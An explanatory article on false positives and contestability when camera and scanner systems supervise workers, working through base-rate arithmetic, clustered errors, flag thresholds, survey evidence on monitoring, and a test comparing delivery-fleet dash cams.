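# False positives and contestability when AI systems supervise human workers

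## How do AI systems supervise workers, and what counts as a false positive?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of what human managers used to do: assign tasks, monitor the work, judge the results, and reward or punish workers. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, define it roughly this way and add that the software may or may not include artificial intelligence. Wood (2021), in *Algorithmic Management*, traces the term to a 2015 paper by Lee and colleagues. He finds that the practice is most developed on platforms such as Uber, and that warehouses are the main example among conventional employers.

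Machines helped supervise workers long before AI systems did. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) notes that employers with assembly lines and computer terminals already recorded how long each task took and how long a worker spent away from the station. According to the paper, cameras, sensors and software now capture far more of what a worker does, respond at once, and are harder for the worker to understand. The paper divides an employer's control into direction (what to do), evaluation (how it went) and discipline (punishment and reward). A wrongful accusation by a machine starts as a mistake in evaluation, and how much it hurts the worker depends on how closely the employer ties discipline to evaluation.

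Employers have ordinary reasons for wanting these systems. According to GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, a report from the US government's auditor, the systems provide information that helps employers improve their operations. Hertel-Fernandez (2024), in *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, describes cameras that warn people working with heavy machinery before they get hurt, and location trackers with panic buttons for hotel housekeepers. In a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, 60% of managers who use such tools thought their own decisions had improved. More consistent decisions could also benefit workers, but Tung, Sonn and colleagues (2025), in *When ‘Bossware’ Manages Workers*, a report from a US workers' advocacy group, argue that automated standards are often opaque and rigid, and that workers struggle to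 contest the errors.

### From sensor to write-up

The cameras that Amazon began installing in delivery vans in 2021 have four lenses, covering the road, the driver and the sides of the vehicle. According to Fortune (2023), they record all the time and look for 16 kinds of safety violation. In warehouses, the sensor is more often the worker's handheld barcode scanner. Wood describes scanners that track location, tell the worker which item to fetch next, and show the time allowed for it, usually about a minute. The system also records gaps between scans, which Amazon calls time off task.

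Software then turns the recording into a category. Sometimes a trained model does this, as when it recognises a stop sign or a yawn in an image. Sometimes a fixed rule is enough, such as a limit on minutes without a scan or a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead. Tung and colleagues use the term "automated decision system" for software that reduces data to a simplified output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation, that assists or replaces someone's judgement. The simplification is intentional, but it loses information, as when a few seconds of traffic around the van are reduced to the label "following too closely".

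The system stores a flag, an automatic report that a worker may have broken a rule or missed a standard. In Amazon's vans, an event such as harsh braking also triggers an upload of the footage, Threatpost reported.

The system then converts flags into scores. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, describes a scheme in which a driver loses points for breaching any threshold that Amazon has set. The weekly score shows the deduction but not the car that cut in, so a manager has to go back to the footage to learn anything about the traffic.

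Finally, when the score meets a threshold, the worker faces a consequence. This may be mild, such as a coaching session, or it may be lost pay. Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021) describes a driver whose camera data helped determine his weekly bonus. The worker may also receive a write-up, a formal disciplinary record such as a warning, based wholly or partly on flags. The most serious consequence is dismissal or its platform equivalent, deactivation, in which the company blocks the worker's account. Some employers set no fixed threshold and instead rank workers against each other and select those at the bottom for discipline, a practice that Tung and colleagues describe. A few wrong flags can then be enough to push someone into the bottom group, which always includes someone, however well everyone works.

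A person can step in at several points in this process. A reviewer may watch the clip before the flag goes any further. A supervisor may look into the score before issuing a write-up, or listen to the worker afterwards. Any such check, before or after someone acts on the output, is called human review. Sources disagree about how much of it happens. *The Algorithmic Management of work and its implications in different contexts*, a paper for the European Commission, says that full automation of management is impossible in regular workplaces. Wood thinks complete automation may be rare, and cites the food-delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodora, which kept human dispatchers to watch riders and sort out problems. Tung and colleagues say that employers sometimes discipline and dismiss workers with no human involvement.

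These claims conflict less than they seem to. Nearly every employer has a manager involved, but that manager may never open the footage or may have no power to delete the flag. Responsibility can also be split between companies. Amazon's spokeswoman told the Washington Examiner that some of the reporting was misleading and that the delivery contractors decide whether to offer incentives for safe driving (*Amazon's AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul*). Threatpost reports that the contractor can ask Amazon for the video but the individual driver cannot.

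### Measuring the errors

A false positive is a flag raised against a worker who did not commit the infraction. Four quantities describe how a detector behaves, and it is easy to mix them up. For a camera that looks for drivers who run stop signs, they are:

- Sensitivity: out of all the times drivers really run a stop sign, the share that the camera flags.
- False positive rate: out of all the times drivers stop lawfully, the share that the camera flags anyway.
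- Base rate: out of all the times drivers come to a stop sign, the share in which they really run it.
- Precision: out of all the flags the camera raises, the share that are correct. The remaining flags are wrong.

The false positive rate and precision cause the most confusion because both seem to measure how often the system is wrong. The false positive rate is the share of innocent driving that gets flagged, while precision is the share of flags that are correct. A manager reviewing a flag needs to know the precision. A low false positive rate doesn't guarantee high precision, because when an infraction is rare, false flags can outnumber real offences even if only a small share of innocent driving is flagged. An advertised "accuracy" could refer to any of these measures or a blend of them, so the figure means little unless the vendor explains how it was calculated.

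None of the four shows whether a worker can get a mistake corrected. Contestability is a worker's practical ability to learn of a decision, see the evidence, dispute the decision before someone able to change it, and obtain a remedy. A driver who knows about the lost points but can't get the clip lacks the evidence needed to dispute them. Human review alone doesn't provide contestability, because a reviewer can confirm a flag without the worker knowing.

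### Three kinds of wrongful flag

Sometimes the system misperceives what happened and records an offence that never took place. For example, it might mistake a yield sign for a stop sign and flag a driver who slowed down, saw that the road was clear and rolled through, as the law allows.

When another car cuts in front of the van, the system correctly detects that the gap is too short. But the van's driver did not cause this and can only brake in response. Drivers who spoke to Vice complained about flags like this.

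In other cases, the system correctly detects what the worker did, but the rule doesn't account for a good reason for doing it. For example, if a bush hides the cross street, a driver might stop slightly past the stop sign, at the first spot with a view of oncoming traffic. The Washington Examiner relayed a similar complaint from drivers about blind intersections.

The yield-sign flag is clearly a false positive, and the cut-in flag should count as one too, because the driver didn't close the gap. Whether the bush flag is a false positive depends on the employer's rule. If the rule allows for blind corners, the driver committed no infraction and the flag is a false positive. If every van must stop before the line without exception, the flag is accurate and the driver's objection is to the rule. An employer could defend such a rule because it leaves no room for favouritism and because a van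 that stops past the line may be standing where pedestrians cross. Still, the flag is wrongful in a broader sense, because a supervisor standing at that corner would probably have let it go, and a write-up that omits the bush gives a misleading picture of how the person drives.

The distinction matters because the worker needs different evidence in each case. A still image is enough to show what kind of sign it was. For the cut-in, somebody has to watch the video from the seconds before the flag. For the bush, somebody has to know the intersection or ask the driver.

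Vendors' accuracy figures usually cover only misperception because of how detectors are tested. The tester collects clips, has people label what each one shows, and counts how often the software agrees with the labels. Labellers answer a question such as "was the van too close to the vehicle ahead?" If another driver has just cut in front of the van, the labeller answers yes, the software flags the clip, and the test counts the flag as correct, even though the van driver didn't cause the short gap. A system could therefore match the label on every clip and still wrongly flag drivers on every shift.

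A vendor can reasonably leave questions of fault and excuse to its customers, because it sells the same detector to many fleets with different rules. In the scheme that Automotive Fleet describes, for example, Amazon set the thresholds. The camera may also not record what excuses the driver. But because the vendor's test leaves out fault and excuses, its error rate is at best a lower bound on the share of flags that are wrongful, even if the test clips resemble real driving.

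### How common are automated monitoring and discipline?

Estimates run from a few percent to 90%, mostly because the surveys ask about different things.

The highest adoption figures come from an OECD survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The OECD counted a firm as an adopter of algorithmic management if it used at least one of 15 kinds of tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Adoption was 90% in the United States, an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition, which includes firms that only use software to draw up shift schedules. In the four European countries, an average of 67% of firms used monitoring tools and 35% used evaluation tools. Across all six countries, 14% of firms used tools to sanction poor performance, the closest thing in the survey to automated discipline.

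Desmarais (2025) reports in Euronews that a study for the European Commission found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made. This is much lower than the OECD's eight in ten, but both figures could be right.

Surveys of workers are probably more useful here because they separate one practice from another. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, based on telephone interviews with 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. In that survey, 37% of workers had their hours digitally monitored, 12% were automatically ranked against colleagues, and 13% automatically received points or prizes for performance. Only 7% said that a low rating could automatically cancel or suspend their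 shifts, though in Spain it was 16%. This last figure is the most relevant to how scores lead to penalties, but it reflects what workers said could happen, not what had happened to them.

In *OSH Pulse* (2025), a poll by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA) with 25,688 interviews that spring, about a quarter of workers said algorithms supervise or monitor their work and behaviour. The wording is broad, and respondents had to decide for themselves what an algorithm is.

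In the United States, Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,273 workers in July 2024. Some 68% reported at least one form of electronic monitoring, 45% reported cameras and 37% reported productivity tracking. When asked what the technology was for, 42% of monitored workers said protecting health and safety, and 31% said discipline. He stresses that these are perceptions, since workers may not know about a system that is there, or may believe in one that isn't. Among workers who strongly agreed that their employer used monitoring for discipline, 57% said they worked faster than was healthy or safe, against 14% of those who strongly disagreed. He found no such relationship where workers thought the purpose was safety or better performance. The survey can't show which causes which.

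Delivery and warehouse work look more heavily monitored than most. *Amazon Drives Low Wages* (Schneider, Weil and colleagues, 2025) found that 60% of both Amazon's drivers and its warehouse workers surveyed from 2020 to 2024 reported a leaderboard at work. The same share reported frequent feedback from a device about their speed. Only 279 respondents were Amazon drivers, so the figure for drivers has a margin of error of about six percentage points. *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers* (Mac, Yelin and colleagues) found that 38% of workers said somebody kept track of how fast they worked, and 24% feared losing their job over their pace or over taking breaks. The question about tracking didn't mention software, so the 38% could include workers timed by a human supervisor.

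These figures all measure exposure, expectation or fear, not the number of write-ups or how many were mistaken. A few surveys do cover what happens when a system gets something wrong. In the OECD survey, the most common concern among managers who use the tools was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, which 28% named. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), about 38% of US union members said their contract had at least one provision on automated management and surveillance. The most common kind requires the employer to tell workers that the tools are in use. Eurofound's *A new world of work* presents a 2024 survey of working conditions in the EU that asked directly about disagreements with automated decisions. A computer programme decided some element of the job for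 26% of workers. Just over half of them, or 15% of all workers, said there was a clear procedure for raising a disagreement with an automated decision. The remainder, about one in nine of all workers, were subject to such decisions but did not report a clear procedure.

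## Why can most flags be wrong when the detector is accurate?

False flags can outnumber correct ones when an infraction is rare, because nearly everything the detector checks is innocent. Anyone who knows the base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate can calculate what share of flags will be wrong.

### Counting the flags

In an invented example, delivery drivers pass 10,000 stop signs and run 1% of them, which makes 100 violations. The camera's sensitivity is 95%, so it flags 95 of these. Its false positive rate is 2%, so it also wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 lawful stops. The manager receives 293 flags, of which 95 are correct. Precision is therefore 95/293, or about 32%, and roughly two in three flags are for drivers who stopped.

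The vendor could truthfully advertise this camera as 98% accurate, because it classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 passes correctly. (A camera that never flagged anyone would score 99%.)

If drivers instead run 20% of the signs, the same camera correctly flags 1,900 of the 2,000 violations and wrongly flags 160 of the 8,000 lawful stops, so precision is about 92%. The table adds two base rates for this invented camera, with averages per 10,000 passes.

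| Base rate | Real violations | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.5 | 200 | 5% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 5% | 500 | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,900 | 160 | 92% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes from row to row because most stops are lawful in all four cases, so precision varies with the number of correct flags. Precision therefore falls as drivers improve, and a fleet that has used cameras successfully for years should trust each new flag less than it did at the start. If coaching halves the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%, the manager still gets about 199 wrong flags but fewer than 50 correct ones, and precision drops to about 19%.

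### From counts to a formula

The same calculation works for any detector:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of all passes that produce a correct flag, and the bottom line is the share that produce any flag. This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence. It is often easier to use with odds:

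odds that a flag is correct = (base rate / (1 − base rate)) × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. It is how many times more likely the camera is to flag a violation than a lawful stop. For the invented camera it is 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. At a base rate of 1%, the odds of a violation are 1 to 99 before the camera flags a stop. Multiplying by 47.5 gives odds of about 0.48 to 1 after a flag, which is again a precision of 32%.

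*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates the likelihood ratio needed to reach a given precision. The paper is about software that predicts which US defendants will commit violence before trial, but the arithmetic applies to any detector. At a base rate of 1%, a likelihood ratio of 99 makes half the flags correct, and a ratio of 891 makes 90% correct. At a base rate of 10%, the ratios needed are only 9 and 81.

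To have a likelihood ratio of 891, a camera with 95% sensitivity can wrongly flag only about one lawful stop in 940. Catching every violation would raise the invented camera's precision only from 32% to 34%, so a vendor who wants better precision at low base rates has to reduce the errors on lawful stops.

### Drug tests, lie detectors and roadside cameras

Base-rate reasoning about workers is older than AI cameras. *Predictive Probabilities In Employee Drug-Testing* (Gleason and Barnum, 1991) used studies in which researchers sent laboratories prepared urine samples disguised as ordinary ones. In the more recent study, the laboratories reported drugs in 0.2% of the clean samples and 68.9% of the samples that contained them. If 20.2% of workers use drugs, the share that tested positive in wholesale trade, about one positive result in 70 is wrong. If 0.1% do, roughly the share that tested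 positive at the US Customs Service, three in four are wrong.

The Customs Service figure is the share of employees who tested positive, which can differ from the share who used drugs. A rate of 0.139% among 3,600 employees means five positive tests. A laboratory with a false positive rate of 0.2% would report about seven positives among 3,600 people who used no drugs. So either the Customs Service's laboratory had a lower false positive rate than those in the study, or all five of its positives could have been false. Similarly, an employer with a camera knows how many flags the camera raises but usually not how often drivers break the rule. In the stop-sign example, the camera flags 2.9% of passes, nearly three times the real violation rate.

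Gleason and Barnum sometimes overstate their argument. Using an older and worse set of laboratory results and a base rate of 8.8%, they calculate that 28% of positives are wrong. They conclude that a positive test would be highly unlikely to provide a preponderance of evidence, the usual standard of proof in US civil cases. But preponderance means "more likely than not", and a result that is right 72% of the time meets that standard. It would probably fall just short of the stricter "clear and convincing" standard, which US federal judges put at about 75% on average in a survey that Pollanen cites. A flag from the invented camera, which is right 32% of the time, would meet neither standard unless the employer had other evidence.

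In a later paper, *The Credibility of Drug Tests*, Barnum and Gleason (1994) consider a much better test, which never misses a drug user and wrongly accuses only one clean person in 2,000. If 0.1% of the workforce uses drugs, a third of the people it flags are still innocent. They propose testing in several stages until the share of accusations that are false is acceptably low, and suggest using the same reasoning for other kinds of employee evaluation. Retesting only helps if the later test doesn't repeat the earlier one's mistake, so running the same footage through the same software twice would achieve nothing.

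The most extreme numbers come from lie detectors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical 10,000 employees in US security agencies, 20 of whom are serious violators. A test set to catch 16 of the 20 would also implicate about 1,600 innocent colleagues, even if it were more accurate than polygraphs are likely to be in practice. The Council warns against taking its exact figures literally, because they rest on a simplified model, but it expects the orders of magnitude to hold. It also found that the base rate affected the ratio of wrong to right results much more than the test's accuracy did.

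The same report shows that the reliability of a flag depends on prior suspicion. In one of its examples, a failed polygraph is correct 81% of the time if investigators already have grounds to think the suspect is 50% likely to be guilty. When the same test is used to screen a workforce in which one person in 1,000 is guilty, a failed result is correct 0.4% of the time. Likewise, a camera flag is more likely to be correct if a pedestrian has already complained about that van at that corner than if it comes from a routine review of every driver's week.

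Software that looks for drug theft by hospital staff is closer to the systems that now watch drivers. Knight, May and colleagues, several of whom worked for the vendor, trained a model to label medication transactions as high or low risk (*Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*, 2022). It correctly cleared 95.9% of the low-risk transactions in a test sample, so its false positive rate was 4.1%. They then ran it on 27.9 million past transactions by about 20,800 clinicians. It detected all 22 known cases of theft, on average 160 days sooner than the hospitals had.

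Detecting known thieves early is a real benefit, since stolen painkillers can mean infected or undertreated patients, but it doesn't show how many honest nurses the software would also flag. If the software wrongly flagged 4.1% of the 27.9 million transactions, it would produce over a million false flags, or about 55 per clinician. This isn't an estimate of the real number, because the "high-risk" label in the test came from a rule of thumb that picked out the top 2% of transactions by risk score. The 4.1% measures disagreement with that rule, not with proof of theft, so a hospital can't use the 95.9% figure to judge how much to trust a flag.

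In the Australian state of Queensland, cameras photograph passing motorists to catch phone use and missing seatbelts. The cameras monitor public roads, not workplaces, but their task is similar to an in-cab camera's. According to Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the AI made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and passed 2.7 million of them to the vendor's human reviewers. The reviewers referred about 137,000 to the state's revenue office, which issued 114,000 fines. The AI screened out 98.7% of assessments, but only about 4% of those it passed on ended in a fine.

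The 4% isn't quite the AI's precision, because a reviewer may reject a photo for being unclear rather than because the driver was innocent, and the AI can assess the same photo once for phones and once for seatbelts. The auditors also describe the large volume of reviews as a way to check more of the AI's assessments while its accuracy improves, so some of the excess reviews appear to be intentional. Still, the proportions match what the formula predicts for a rare offence. Only about one assessment in 1,800 led to a fine, and at that base rate a flag justifies little more than looking at the photo.

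### How flags accumulate

Employers seldom dismiss anyone over one flag and more often wait for several. This sounds like a strong safeguard because a coincidence is unlikely to happen three times.

Suppose the stop-sign camera's false positive rate falls tenfold, to 0.2%. At a 1% base rate, its precision is now about 83%. A driver who never runs a stop sign and makes 500 stops a week can still expect one false flag a week (500 × 0.002). All of this driver's flags are wrong, because the 83% is an average over the whole fleet, including drivers who do run stop signs.

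If one wrong flag makes another neither more nor less likely, the weekly count approximately follows a Poisson distribution. This driver gets no flags in about 37% of weeks, one in 37%, two in 18%, and three or more in about 8%. If the employer issues a write-up for any week with three or more flags, the chance of getting through thirteen weeks without a write-up is about 34% (0.92^13). So about 66% of blameless drivers would get at least one write-up in a quarter.

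*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators, each with a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 indicators chosen in advance is practically zero. But the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000, so in a city of a million innocent people it flags about 226. A safety score that adds up many kinds of event over many shifts can flag workers by coincidence in a similar way.

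An employer could fairly reply that repeated flags are much better evidence than a single flag. A driver who really runs 1% of stop signs collects between five and six flags in an average week and reaches three in about 93% of weeks, against 8% for the blameless driver. The evidence also gets stronger over time. Over thirteen weeks, the blameless driver expects 13 flags and the other about 75. An employer that acted only on a quarterly average of three flags a week would almost never punish the blameless driver, because the chance that a driver with 13 expected flags receives at least 39 is less than one in ten million. The "any bad week" rule is dangerous because a blameless driver has thirteen separate chances to reach three flags by bad luck.

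Everything in that reply depends on independence.

### When the same worker gets all the errors

Camera systems tend to repeat the same mistakes. If the software misreads a particular sign today, it will probably misread it tomorrow, and a driver whose route passes that sign will be flagged every day. A camera that mistakes one person's naturally narrow eyes for closed ones will report that person as drowsy shift after shift. The false positive rate can therefore be 0.2% across the fleet but many times higher for a few drivers.

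Suppose 100 blameless drivers make 500 stops a week each, and the fleet gets about 100 false flags a week. If the errors are independent, about eight drivers reach three flags in a given week, and they are mostly different drivers each time. But suppose ten drivers share a depot near a badly placed sign and receive all 100 flags, while the other 90 have clean records. Those ten average ten flags a week, reach the limit almost every week, and finish the quarter with about 130 flags each, well above the 75 or so expected of someone who really runs 1% of stop signs. The quarterly average protected drivers well from random errors, but here it makes these ten look like the worst drivers in the company.

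When false flags cluster on the same drivers, fewer people are falsely accused, but each is in a worse position, because a driver with 130 flags who blames the camera is hard to believe. Pollanen makes the general point that correlation between errors leaves the average number of false matches unchanged but makes very high counts more likely.

A British court considered a similar problem in a case about Horizon, the accounting software that the Post Office supplied to sub-postmasters, who run branches on its behalf. Nearly 600 of them sued, saying that bugs had produced shortfalls for which the Post Office held them responsible. The 2019 judgment, available from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), sets out the statistical argument of the Post Office's expert witness. He imagined a bug that had occurred 16 times in 19 years, across roughly three million monthly branch accounts. After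 adjusting for the claimants' branches being smaller than average, he calculated a two-in-a-million chance that the bug would affect a given claimant's branch in a given month. On his figures, Horizon would have needed 50,000 such bugs to give that branch even a one-in-ten chance of being affected that month.

The judge rejected the method as obviously flawed because it assumed that bugs affected branches at random and that the claimants were a random sample. One bug affected sub-postmasters who also ran an outreach branch, and the claimants' expert recalled that it had hit a single branch five times. When the Post Office's barrister compared bugs to lightning, the expert answered that it would be very unusual for one person to be struck five times. The bug went undiscovered for five years, and its effects looked like human error.

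Bentham's Gaze's *Resolving disputes through computer evidence* (2019) explains the other mistake. The Post Office's expert spread the estimated losses from bugs evenly over all sub-postmasters, and so attributed at most £25,000 of losses to the claimants, who were claiming £18.7 million. But people had joined the claim because they thought bugs had affected them, so bugs had quite likely affected them more than others.

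This was base-rate reasoning used against the people accused, and a manager could easily repeat it with a camera. The manager might argue that a driver with ten flags this week must be guilty because the camera wrongly flags only one lawful stop in 500. But that rate is an average over every driver and sign, and it may not hold for a driver with that many flags. Checking where the flags came from would help more than further arithmetic. Ten flags at one junction suggest a problem with the sign or the camera, especially if other drivers get flags there too. Ten flags at ten junctions are harder to explain as errors, though a badly fitted camera could still cause them.

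### More work, more flags

Workers who do more of the monitored activity collect more false flags, even if the camera's false positive rate is the same for everyone. Pollanen gives an example of two neighbourhoods under different levels of surveillance, and his numbers also apply to drivers. At a false positive rate of 0.2%, a blameless driver who makes 250 stops a week gets an average of 0.5 false flags, and one who makes 1,000 stops gets an average of two. The chance of reaching three flags in a week is about 1.4% for the first driver and 32% for the second. Four times the exposure leads to about 23 times the risk because the three-flag limit is far above the first driver's average but close to the second's.

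City drivers with a stop sign on every block would get more false flags, as would anyone who takes extra shifts, because the system checks them more often. The two experts in the Horizon case disagreed about a lot, but even the claimants' expert accepted that more transactions probably meant more exposure to bugs.

Pollanen argues that only equal surveillance, not a different threshold, can remove such disparities. That may be right for city governments, but an employer has an easier option because it usually knows how many stops each driver made. It can count flags per thousand stops instead of flags per week. This removes most of the penalty for working more, but a rate based on few stops varies a lot by chance, so two unlucky flags could give a part-timer a very high rate.

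Counting per stop doesn't help if some stops are harder than others. Pollanen's paper on defendants includes a simplified model of two groups with the same 3% offending rate. Innocent people in the first group have a 15% chance of picking up any given mark on their record, compared with 35% in the second, because police watch the second group more. The same scoring rule is correct for 64% of the people it flags in the first group and 11% in the second. A driver score that adds up harsh braking, short following distances and similar events could likewise be wrong more often when it flags people who work in heavy traffic.

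### Moving the threshold

Most detectors don't simply output "violation" or "no violation". They calculate a score for how strongly the image resembles a violation, and somebody chooses the score at which the system raises a flag. A higher threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more real infractions. Here are three settings for the stop-sign camera, again with invented rates, 10,000 passes and a base rate of 1%:

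| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Violations missed | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 6% | 1 | 594 | 14% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| High | 70% | 0.3% | 30 | 30 | 70% |

Moving from the middle setting to the high one prevents 168 wrong flags but misses 25 more violations. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens at those 25 stop signs and what the company does with the flags, which are not statistical questions. The National Research Council describes the same choice in polygraph screening, between a "suspicious" threshold that catches most violators and a "friendly" one that accuses few people. It notes that a friendly threshold can still deter misconduct, as long as employees don't know exactly how lenient it is.

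Only a better detector reduces both false flags and missed infractions at once. Vendors sometimes recalibrate instead, rescaling the scores so that, for example, events scored at 80% turn out to be real 80% of the time. A manager who sees "32% likely" beside a flag may then treat it with proper caution. But Pollanen proves that rescaling does not change the trade-off between the two kinds of error if it keeps events in the same order.

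### When wrong flags matter less

The base-rate problem is much milder for common infractions. If drivers exceed the speed limit on a fifth of a route's roads, a speeding flag from a camera like the invented one will usually be right. The same dashboard can therefore show reliable flags for speeding and very unreliable ones for rare events such as falling asleep. A single accuracy figure for the whole system would hide the difference.

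Low precision can also be acceptable if a wrong flag does little harm. The invented camera raises about two wrong flags for each correct one, so acting on every flag makes sense if correcting a real violation does more than twice as much good as a wrong flag does harm. That seems plausible for a spoken reminder in the cab. A blameless driver loses a second or two and knows the camera was mistaken, while a careless driver may stop properly next time. However, drivers may start to ignore a prompt that is usually wrong.

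For dismissal, however, an employer should want at least 90% confidence if it thinks that wrongly dismissing a good driver is nine times as bad as keeping a dangerous one. At a base rate of 1%, reaching that confidence from a single flag would take the likelihood ratio of 891 from Pollanen's calculation, nearly nineteen times the invented camera's ratio. The employer could reach 90% by adding other evidence, such as the footage.

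A company may reasonably choose a low threshold so that the cab warns drivers early and often. If the same flags also lower the weekly score that determines bonuses or write-ups, the company is disciplining drivers with a level of precision it chose for reminders. It could avoid this by using a separate, higher threshold for anything that goes on a driver's record.

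## How accurate are driver-monitoring cameras?

In tests where a driver broke rules on purpose, driver-monitoring cameras detected some infractions well, such as an unfastened seatbelt, and others badly, such as a phone hidden in the driver's lap. There is much less evidence on how often the cameras flag drivers who did nothing wrong. For drowsiness alarms, the reported share that are false ranges from about three in four, in a Chinese truck fleet in 2022, to the one in ten or fewer that vendors claim.

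### From image to infraction

A fleet camera typically has one lens facing the road and another facing the driver, and it also records speed, location and sudden changes in motion. The software infers distraction or drowsiness from signs that usually accompany them, such as a lowered head or closed eyes. Many false flags occur when innocent behaviour produces the same signs.

A camera system may identify phone use from the phone itself, a hand at the ear or a head that keeps dropping. *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (Camden, Soccolich and colleagues, 2023) quotes the vendor Lytx as saying its software can infer texting from repeated downward looks, even when the phone is out of view. This method can catch a driver who is hiding a phone, but it could also flag a delivery driver who keeps checking a parcel label.

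To detect other distractions, the software locates points on the face, estimates where the driver is looking, and starts a timer when the gaze leaves the road. Companies rarely allow more than four seconds before an alert, according to the *Fatigue and Distraction Detection Technology (FDDT) Summary* (2024) from Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator. Some in the industry told the regulator that distraction incidents are more frequent in local work, where drivers constantly check their mirrors and the space around the vehicle. A camera that faces only the driver can't distinguish a glance at a cyclist from a glance at a shop window. *A Contextual Analysis of Driver-Facing and Dual-View Video Inputs for Distraction Detection* (2025) links this lack of context to high false positive rates.

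Drowsiness detection relies mostly on the eyelids. One common measure is the eye aspect ratio, roughly the height of the eye opening divided by its width. Suppose the software treats any ratio below 0.20 as a closed eye. A driver whose open eyes measure 0.30 can squint a good deal without falling below that threshold, but one whose open eyes measure 0.22 has almost no margin, unless the software adjusts the threshold to each face. Looking down also lowers the eyelids. The software therefore waits to see whether the eyes stay closed, usually for no more than 2.5 seconds, according to NHVR.

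Darkness, glare and glasses make a driver's eyes harder for cameras to read. Many cameras add infrared light, which works at night and passes through most sunglasses but not all. *Innovative Driver Monitoring Systems and On-Board-Vehicle Devices in a Smart-Road Scenario*, a review of commercial products, describes one dash cam as unaffected by any glasses the driver may wear. However, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), who used footage from working trucks in *Semantically-Enhanced Feature Extraction with CLIP and Transformer Networks for Driver Fatigue Detection*, list sunglasses, face masks and reflections from ordinary glasses among the things that complicated their analysis. They add that some face-tracking software fails when the driver's head turns too far, and that models can confuse yawning with eating or talking.

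To detect close following, the road-facing camera estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead and divides it by the van's speed to get the gap in seconds. At 50 mph, a one-second gap is about 22 metres. If the limit is one second and the camera underestimates distance by 10%, it measures an acceptable 1.1-second gap as 0.99 seconds and may flag it.

How long a short gap must last before the camera flags it also matters, especially when another car cuts in. Suppose a car pulls in one second ahead of a van doing 50 mph, and the van's driver eases off to 47 mph. The gap takes about seven seconds to grow to 1.5 seconds. In 2023, Lytx's threshold was a gap under 1.5 seconds that lasted four seconds, so its camera would flag this careful driver. Motive, a competitor, used a gap of one second that lasted ten seconds, so its camera would not.

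Stop-sign detection combines an image of the sign with the vehicle's speed, and some systems also use a map of known signs. Motive's 2023 rule flagged a driver who did not slow below 6 mph within seven seconds of the sign leaving the camera's view. Even when the speed reading is accurate, a system can flag a driver who had no duty to stop, because the camera read a sign that faces a side road or the map lists a sign that the city has since removed.

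### The Virginia Tech comparison

The best-known comparison of fleet cameras is by Camden and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI). In spring 2023, they mounted cameras from Motive, Samsara and Lytx side by side in one truck on a closed test track. One driver then broke six rules on purpose, about 39 times each, by day, at twilight and at night. Motive paid for the study and chose the behaviours to test. The table shows how often each camera alerted the driver.

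| Staged behaviour | Motive | Samsara | Lytx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 95% | 38% | 28% |
| Texting, phone held up | 92% | 47% | 18% |
| Texting, phone in lap | 53% | 15% | 8% |
| Close following | 67% | 18% | 28% |
| Rolling through a stop sign | 77% | 0% | Alert switched off |
| No seatbelt | 100% | Alert not properly enabled | 100% |

These figures are sensitivities, so they measure only missed infractions. They can't be used to calculate precision, the share of alerts that are correct, because the driver was breaking a rule in every trial. A camera that sounded every alert continuously would have scored 100%. The researchers noted false alarms during the trials but say they did not assess them in depth. The clearest evidence on false alarms is the missing Lytx result for stop signs. Lytx had switched off that alert for all its customers because it raised so many false alarms.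 The researchers learned this by phoning the company, which had not mentioned it on its website.

Lighting greatly affected some results. Lytx's camera detected 73% of the phone calls by day and none at night. The camera's position on the windshield also affected the texting results, even though all three positions met the vendors' instructions. Motive's 77% for stop signs came from only 39 trials, so even if the trials were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 62% to 87%.

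Some of the misses may be due to the cameras' settings. The test driver stayed about one second behind the lead vehicle, which was also Motive's and Samsara's threshold, so neither camera would have counted a slightly longer gap as an infraction. The settings can't explain why Samsara detected 0% of the stop-sign violations, because the truck rolled through at 15 mph, above Samsara's 10 mph threshold.

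Motive's camera alerted the driver in 67% of the close-following trials, but in all of them it either alerted the driver or recorded the event on the dashboard that managers see. In about a third of the trials, a manager could therefore have seen an event without the driver being alerted, and the driver might not know to dispute it.

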